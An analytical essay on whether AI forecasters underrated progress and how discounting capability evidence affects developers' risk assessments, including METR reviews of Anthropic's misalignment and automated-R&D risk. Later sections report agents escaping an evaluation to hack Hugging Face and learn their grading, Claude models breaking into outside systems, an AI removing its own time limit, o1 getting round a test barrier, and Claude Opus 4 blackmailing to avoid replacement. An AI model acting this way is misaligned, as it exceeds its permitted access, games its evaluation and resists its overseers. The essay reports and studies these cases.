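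| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

General progress in language models underlies all four results, so the misses aren't independent, and multiplying the probabilities would overstate how badly the forecasters did. But the probability of all four happening can't be higher than that of the least likely one. On these figures, the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of at most 2.3%, and the experts at most 8.6%.

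The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, for which such a formula tends to work well.

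The best recent result for forecasters comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X, predicted the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI published the analysis. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores, but the table doesn't show this.

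| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was less impressive than it looks. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the median forecast made before its announcement. Epoch AI found that forecasts from before o3 were about 30 points too low and those from after it about 10 points too high, so the median of 40% came partly from errors that offset each other. The forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88%. OpenAI's later audit implied that a model without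 inside knowledge would struggle to score above 84%, so the predicted score may have been close to impossible for reasons that had little to do with AI.

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Only one of their five median forecasts was clearly too high, and they underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, even though people with such views might have been expected to overestimate the scores.

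### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters did much worse on unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts of more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

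A median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, and is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't arrived already, the chance that it happens within two years is:

1 − 0.5^(2/30) = 4.5%

Other forecasters gave similar figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, but only 10% by 2027. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave 7% by the end of 2027. Events with a probability of 5% or 10% do happen, so this one alone wouldn't prove that the forecasters were biased. Their forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were also too low, which is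 stronger evidence of bias. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most of the panel expected, and models passed it a year early.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance of a Millennium solution by 2040 at about 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. It also warns that a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The median date for an even chance that they could fully automate every occupation was 2116, though that sounds like much the same thing. Nobody can score either forecast yet, but the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

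### Time horizons

Forecasters can extrapolate from the trend in METR's time horizons. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about 5 hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. If a horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so the forecast depends heavily on which past period is used to estimate T. Cotra published these calculations in her correction.

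| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had relied mostly on the first row, using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and had raised her forecast a little in case the newer trend was real. She now thinks she should have used only the previous year to forecast the next one.

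She may have overcorrected. Kinniment and colleagues' November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her original 24 than to her revised guess of more than 100, though their figure comes from harder tasks.

The older trend's influence is even clearer in the LEAP panel's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. A doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours, and one of four months gives 6.4. The experts' median therefore matches the old trend, though they may not have done this calculation. Todd, who had predicted six hours, says a model had already reached three hours in April. METR published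 a new result, for Anthropic's Mythos, on 8 May, while some people were still filling in the survey.

METR's own early trend was also too slow. The best horizon at 50% reliability was about an hour in March 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026. It reached 27 hours instead, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but that change would have to account for a factor of nearly four for the seven-month trend to have held.

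The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down a lot. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. The revision shows that well-informed people were surprised, but the new forecast can't be judged right or wrong until 2027 is over.

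### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Turing's forecast that machines would often pass for people in a five-minute conversation by about 2000 was more than two decades early. Researchers' forecasts for machine mathematics were first far too early (the 1960s) and then far too late (the 2050s).

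Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Years after those dates, driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. A car that handles ordinary streets well can still fail in rare situations, so people who inferred a general ability from good demonstrations should have given those demonstrations less weight.

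Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an opinionated article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton now admits the job prediction was wrong. His forecast combined a claim about reading images with one about employment. The second doesn't follow from the first, since radiologists do more than read images, and hospitals may order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper.

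Company leaders have a poor record if judged only on whether their dates were right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, had marked five well-known predictions right or wrong by September 2026. The only one it marked right was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked Hinton's wrong, along with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic (AI would write 90% of code by 2025), Musk (AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (AI agents would join the workforce in 2025).

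Todd is much kinder to the leaders, who he thinks were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Both verdicts can be right, because a scorecard treats a date missed by six months the same as one missed by thirty years. Five predictions chosen for being attention-grabbing are also too few to support a percentage. But Todd's rule covers only the last year and a half, and it would have been useless for Musk's predictions about cars.

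Formal forecasts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress either. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Later forecasts may have been too slow partly because progress since 2021 was unusually quick, so a retrospective that covers only those years will make it look as if forecasters consistently underestimate progress.

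People also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website to make numerical forecasts about AI, and found that some were too sure that things would happen and others too sure that they wouldn't. In the AI Digest survey, some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 70% of the time for Cybench and 58% for company revenue, but 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

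### Money, jobs and weddings

Forecasts about the effects of AI were wrong in more varied ways. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says the two companies passed $100 billion in July. They may have passed it later, because Axios reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion lower than a widely quoted figure. The two companies still beat the forecast, with OpenAI at about $50 billion that autumn and Anthropic at around $65 billion in September.

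Even *AI 2027*, which describes an unusually fast route to very powerful AI, projected that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026. On most other measures, it projected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as projected.

This growth has so far had little visible effect on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. People in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern. They predicted 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did.

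Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of the period up to 2026. He correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they reason, then agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, but neither happened to the extent he described. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete. Nardo argues that technical progress is easier to forecast than politics because its trends can be extended on a chart.

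Practical tasks also lag behind mathematics. In January 2026 Cotra listed ten things that AI might do during the year, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, scores them as of 13 August. Among the easier five, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably write a passable visual novel, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. She found no documented case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish. Among the harder five, she thought AI had met the one about publishable mathematics in spirit, though perhaps not in the quality of the writing, but was nowhere near running a wedding for 100 guests.

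Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but her probabilities still look fairly good. They implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August results were roughly on track for that. She also points out that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### The reasons forecasters give

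A forecaster who discounts test results too heavily will probably underestimate AI progress, but so will one who extends the wrong trend or doesn't know about the latest model. The table sorts the published explanations for forecasts that were too low.

| Forecast | Explanation | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Todd on open problems in mathematics | He expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and new insights | Discounting |
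| Todd on benchmarks | He placed his forecasts between a slow older trend and a fast newer one | Older trend |
| Todd on benchmarks | He read a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step | Misread scale |
| Cotra on time horizons | She assumed two doublings a year | Older trend |
| AI Digest survey on Cybench | Some called the tasks hard without extending the trend, and some thought companies would hide high scores | No trend; wrong guess about companies |
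| AI Digest survey on OSWorld | Cautious forecasters thought the tasks needed visual skills that models lacked | A weakness taken for a limit |
| AI Digest survey on revenue | They used an out-of-date starting figure and expected growth of two to three times | Old data; older trend |
| Superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 | They hadn't allowed for Minerva | Missing information |
| Hypermind on benchmarks in 2021 | They may have expected less investment in AI | Underestimated investment |

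Only Todd's expectation about new insights is clearly a case of discounting. He accepted that models could solve very hard problems with known answers, but gave those results less weight as evidence that they could solve open ones. That was reasonable in 2025, when there was little evidence either way, but it turned out to be too cautious. The OSWorld forecasters made a related mistake by treating a current weakness as a lasting one. Epoch AI notes that models could do much of the test without looking at a screen.

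Todd and Cotra doubted that the faster pace would last, not that the recent models could do what the tests showed. Preferring an older trend gives recent results less weight, which someone might also call discounting, but a forecaster can give a model full credit for a five-hour horizon and still be wrong about how soon the next doubling will come.

Some of the other explanations are less certain. Steinhardt inferred the superforecasters' mistake about Minerva from their forecasts. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50%. Readers discussing the 2021 forecasts suggested the explanation about investment. If they were right, those forecasters misjudged how much companies would spend, but may have judged correctly what each dollar would buy.

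Todd and Cotra explained their misses after they knew the outcome, when it is easy to pick a reason that sounds sensible. Rationales written in advance are more reliable, but few exist. For the revenue question, 33 of the AI Digest participants gave one, and 22 of those were too vague for Epoch AI to tell which measure of revenue they meant. Steinhardt's reasoning from 2022 is more useful. He had expected larger models to produce most of the gain on MMLU, and they did. On MATH he had forgotten that later models would also train on more data. Because his final forecast was nearly right, readers could not have found this omission without his notes.

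### Did discounting cause the misses?

Discounting benchmark scores need not lower a forecast of future scores. Someone who believes that models only memorise can still predict a score of 90% next year, because memorising would also raise the score. Discounting should matter more when people use test results to predict something else, such as whether a model will solve an open problem or do a job. People who discounted benchmark scores expected too little of AI in mathematics, but so far they would have been roughly right on employment and GDP.

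People who doubt that benchmarks mean much often expect human-level AI later, so the AI Digest survey allows a rough check of whether such doubts make forecasts worse. Respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task only after 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. The check is weak because people can have many reasons for expecting a late date. Epoch AI mentions Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades but doesn't necessarily expect benchmark scores to rise slowly.

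Some forecasters also gave a new result too much weight. After o3's jump on FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10 points too high. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had thought 75% was reasonable, and he lists over-reacting to o3 as one of his mistakes.

In the clearest single case on the other side, Gary Marcus, who has long argued that language models' results overstate their abilities, rejected a forecast that came true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. This exchange is remembered because of how it turned out, and one such case can't show how often people who heavily discount AI results are wrong.

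All of this evidence is correlational. People who discount test results may also follow AI less closely, use older trends or expect less investment, and any of these could make their forecasts too low. For instance, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave lower probabilities than the AI experts, but they also seem to have missed a major result that the experts knew about.

An experiment could separate the causes by varying them independently. Researchers could recruit 800 forecasters and show all of them the same new test results. A random half would also read a case for discounting the results, for example that the model had practised on similar questions. A separately drawn half would see the trend of the past year, while the rest would see the trend since 2019. A third random half would see companies' planned spending on computing. Everyone would then predict scores on unpublished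 tests, solutions to open problems, and uses of AI at work, all for a date a year ahead. Because the three halves are drawn independently, each comparison would use all 800 people, with 400 in each group.

The researchers would also ask participants how likely a model would be to get those results if it had the capability, and how likely if it didn't. The answers would show whether the argument for discounting had changed how participants weighed the evidence or had only made them more pessimistic. If it had changed how they weighed the evidence, and their forecasts were further off than those of participants who hadn't read it, then discounting would have made their forecasts worse.

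The main difficulty is that all 800 people would be forecasting the same year. Anything that lowered their forecasts would look harmful if AI happened to progress quickly that year and helpful if progress stalled. More participants wouldn't solve this. The experiment would need to include many questions, some from fields where AI has progressed less than expected, and run for several years.

A cheaper study could start now with the 1.7 million words of reasoning that LEAP's participants have written. Readers who didn't know the outcomes could mark which participants had discounted earlier results and which had relied on an older trend. Researchers could then compare the errors of participants with similar expertise and similar forecasts on other questions. Those who heavily discounted earlier results might still differ in some way nobody recorded, but the study would at least use reasons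 people gave before they knew the outcomes.

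## How discounting enters risk assessment

The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes able to cause serious harm. These frameworks are built around if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

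A framework connects test results to action in four steps. The developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It evaluates each new model with exams, simulated break-ins or trials in which volunteers use the model. Staff then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, since a single score is rarely enough to decide. If they think it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or better protection against theft, or stops until it has them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

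Someone who discounts a result will conclude that the model is still below the threshold. Discounting also makes developers prepare too late. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a company that underrates its models fourfold will expect a dangerous capability about seven months too late, and safeguards that it planned to finish just in time will be equally late. An early warning threshold, set below the dangerous level, leaves room for such errors.

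Developers gain from describing a model as highly capable at launch, but they save time and money if a risk assessment finds that the same model falls short of a threshold. They can also change their commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's policy dropped promises to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Publishing these changes makes it easier for outsiders to check whether any of them is a goalpost shift.

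### When to prepare

A simple rule shows when a discount changes what a developer should do. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, L the loss that preparing would avoid if it does, and C the cost of preparing. The developer should prepare if:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Suppose that safeguards cost £4 million and would avoid a loss of £10 million, so C/L is 0.4. An observer who takes a passed exam at face value and puts the probability of the loss at 69% expects the safeguards to save £6.9 million, and should prepare. An observer who suspects that the exam questions leaked and puts the probability at 27% expects the safeguards to save £2.7 million, less than the £4 million they cost, and should wait.

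| Cost of preparing, as a share of the avoidable loss | Decision at 69% | Decision at 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.4 | Prepare | Wait |
| 0.1 | Prepare | Prepare |

The two observers need to settle their disagreement only if the ratio lies between their estimates. For a possible catastrophe, the ratio may be 0.01 or less, and then even a heavy discount on a passed test wouldn't justify waiting. Justifying it would require positive evidence that the model lacks the capability.

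The average cost of a wrong decision is the difference between pL and C. If 69% is the right estimate and the developer waits, it is £2.9 million worse off on average. If 27% is right and it prepares, it wastes £1.3 million on average. In practice, the hard part is estimating L, because nobody has good data on losses from catastrophes that haven't happened.

### "Not shown to be able" and "shown to be unable"

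When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, how reassuring that is depends on how often a model with the capability would fail the same test.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and a model without it would always fail the test. If testers gave the model poor instructions and few tools, a capable model might fail 60% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and lowers the probability only to 37.5%. If testers worked hard to bring out the model's best performance, a capable model might fail only 5% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability to 4.8%. With a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.1, only the thorough test justifies waiting, although both groups of testers could truthfully report that the model did not demonstrate the capability.

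Good tests of this kind are running out. In June 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure, and the results fitted the existing trend. That judgement is reasonable, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the model can't automate such projects. The title of a November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

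Some developers add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI did the same for biological risks with ChatGPT Agent two months later. This approach is justified if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But if no available test can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, every new model will trigger the safeguards, and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

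### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low, but not fully negligible. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers don't want. Samuel Bowman, the lead author, had earlier warned researchers about underclaiming.

A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report.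 Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Some invented numbers show how much this conclusion depends on not underrating the models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is:

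0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If the chance that the model is capable enough is actually 20%, the risk is 1%, twenty times as high. An error in judging capability changes the risk estimate by the same proportion, because neither of the other factors is small enough to compensate. Anthropic begins its argument with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that they do as a limitation. The claim also stops being reassuring as models improve, so each new generation needs a new assessment.

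A separate series of reviews covers the risk that automated research and development (R&D) will let AI speed up its own improvement faster than people can manage. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its coarse questions and the counting of one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. The lack of such reports is a kind of failed search, but it deserves some weight here because people would probably have noticed automation on that scale.

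By summer the margin had shrunk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

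Nobody can measure such a speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In October most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Calling the August figure less than 2 is literally correct but suggests a margin of safety that the evidence doesn't support.

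In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR weighed it fairly. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this problem is general. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control.

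### Biology: a null result and what it covers

The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners do dangerous biology comes from a laboratory study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no lab experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions on methods. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

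Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Biology experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Anyone who predicted a large effect because the models had excellent scores on biology exams was wrong about this trial.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result would therefore occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so an observer who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28 and the probability would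 fall from 50% to 22%. The actual counts, with slightly fewer successes in the AI group, are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than the null result alone.

Other measurements from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully (69% against 55%) and did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. When all the tasks are combined, AI is estimated to have multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

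The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that the models often did even better on their own. The gap between the two studies is a good reason to discount written tests as evidence of what beginners can do in hands-on work.

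Nobody had the trial's results when Anthropic released Opus 4, so they don't show that the precautions of 2025 were a mistake. How well the results apply to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, which people learn mainly by practice, better text would help them little, and the null result might hold for years. If the models gave them bad advice, the result could be out of date as soon as the advice improves.

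*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often been wrong, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A lack of manual skill may still have held the novices back, but it was not the only obstacle, so the null result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

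Developers have kept their precautions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Amodei has said that Anthropic saw worrying results in its own trials of how much its models help people. Repeating the 2025 experiment with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old result.

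### Cybersecurity: doubts about AI hackers

In early 2026 people had good reason to doubt a report that AI had found a serious software flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January because people kept sending worthless ones written by chatbots. Yet a few months earlier he had fixed dozens of real bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools. The bad reports showed how careless people use chatbots, which justified checking each claim, but they were poor evidence of what the best systems could do when experts used them.

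Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March Anthropic's Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in April the company announced Project Glasswing to head off a security crisis. They campaign against building superhuman AI, which gives them a strong reason to choose a striking description. The incidents of that summer are better evidence because they involved real systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded.

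Many security professionals blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions and didn't think that AI had reached a new milestone in hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept the criticism of OpenAI, and think that known methods would have prevented the attack. But a missing precaution only explains how the agents got out, not how they broke into another company's systems. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for arguing that AI will change the world gradually, now say that they underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity and paid too little attention to how unevenly its abilities develop. This admission counts for more because it goes against their general view.

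Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases. It found the fourth in August, while preparing records for METR, seven months after the incident took place in January. A much larger search, of 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

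Kapoor and Narayanan are not certain that AI will give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, but they think the evidence already warrants urgent action. Defenders need time to repair software, so waiting for proof could do far more harm than starting early.

### Do warning signs stop counting once they appear?

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people move the goalposts for danger just as they do for intelligence. Around 2010, he writes, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to its users, do things its makers never intended, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these, and each time the details made the event look boring. Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape, and people leave it to the cybersecurity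 department.

One of Alexander's examples is an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese company Sakana, which ran out of time on a task and removed its own time limit. The programmer Jimmy Koppel investigated and found little to worry about. The software showed a language model an error message and prompted it for a fix, and removing the limit was the obvious fix for a timeout error. In Alexander's other main case, OpenAI asked its o1 model to hack into a protected file, but had set up the test so badly that the file was out of reach. The model used a misconfigured part of the system to start a new copy of the test environment that gave it what it needed.

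Critics can point to more elaborate demonstrations, such as one Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 would often blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. A contrived test like this can show that a model can do something and will do it under certain conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

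Koppel's explanation justifies discounting the Sakana case because it rests on the software's design, not on a wish to be reassured. A harmless program built that way would also have removed the limit, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The o1 case is harder to dismiss. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible, which is what safety researchers had long predicted. The case shows that the model could get around a barrier, whatever its motives.

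Alexander concedes that he can't call any single dismissal wrong, but he worries mainly that no red line will survive. The events of 2026 only partly support this worry. Many security professionals did treat the incidents as routine negligence, much as he imagined. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", though Mowshowitz notes that it later backed away from the letter. But Kapoor and Narayanan describe a fierce public reaction to fairly small harms, and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety. People can evidently still be alarmed by what a real AI has done, at least when it affects someone else's computers.

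### The cost of false alarms

Taking every warning at face value also has drawbacks. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused the company of seeking publicity, and the episode gave people an easy reason to dismiss later warnings. Bowman worries that people will stop listening to researchers who understate what AI can do, and that worry applies equally to researchers who exaggerate it.

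Critics of safety warnings also exaggerate. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader asked for one example of a prediction about AI danger that had turned out false. The reader complained that people kept asserting such predictions existed but either gave no evidence or linked to posts consistent with what had happened. A harmless model doesn't refute a warning that a later one might be dangerous. But if the warning's author never names a model or a date, the warning can't be confirmed either, and it deserves little weight in a decision.

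False alarms also divert effort. A regulator relying on the fourfold improvement in computer-based biology tasks might have written strict rules for chatbots in 2025, although the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on work was still a serious obstacle for novices. Filters that block biology questions can hinder legitimate research, and Amodei says Anthropic's filters are among the precautions that have lost it the most business. Kapoor and Narayanan think the safety community wastes effort by treating any rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They would rather spend money on specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on controlling what agents can access.

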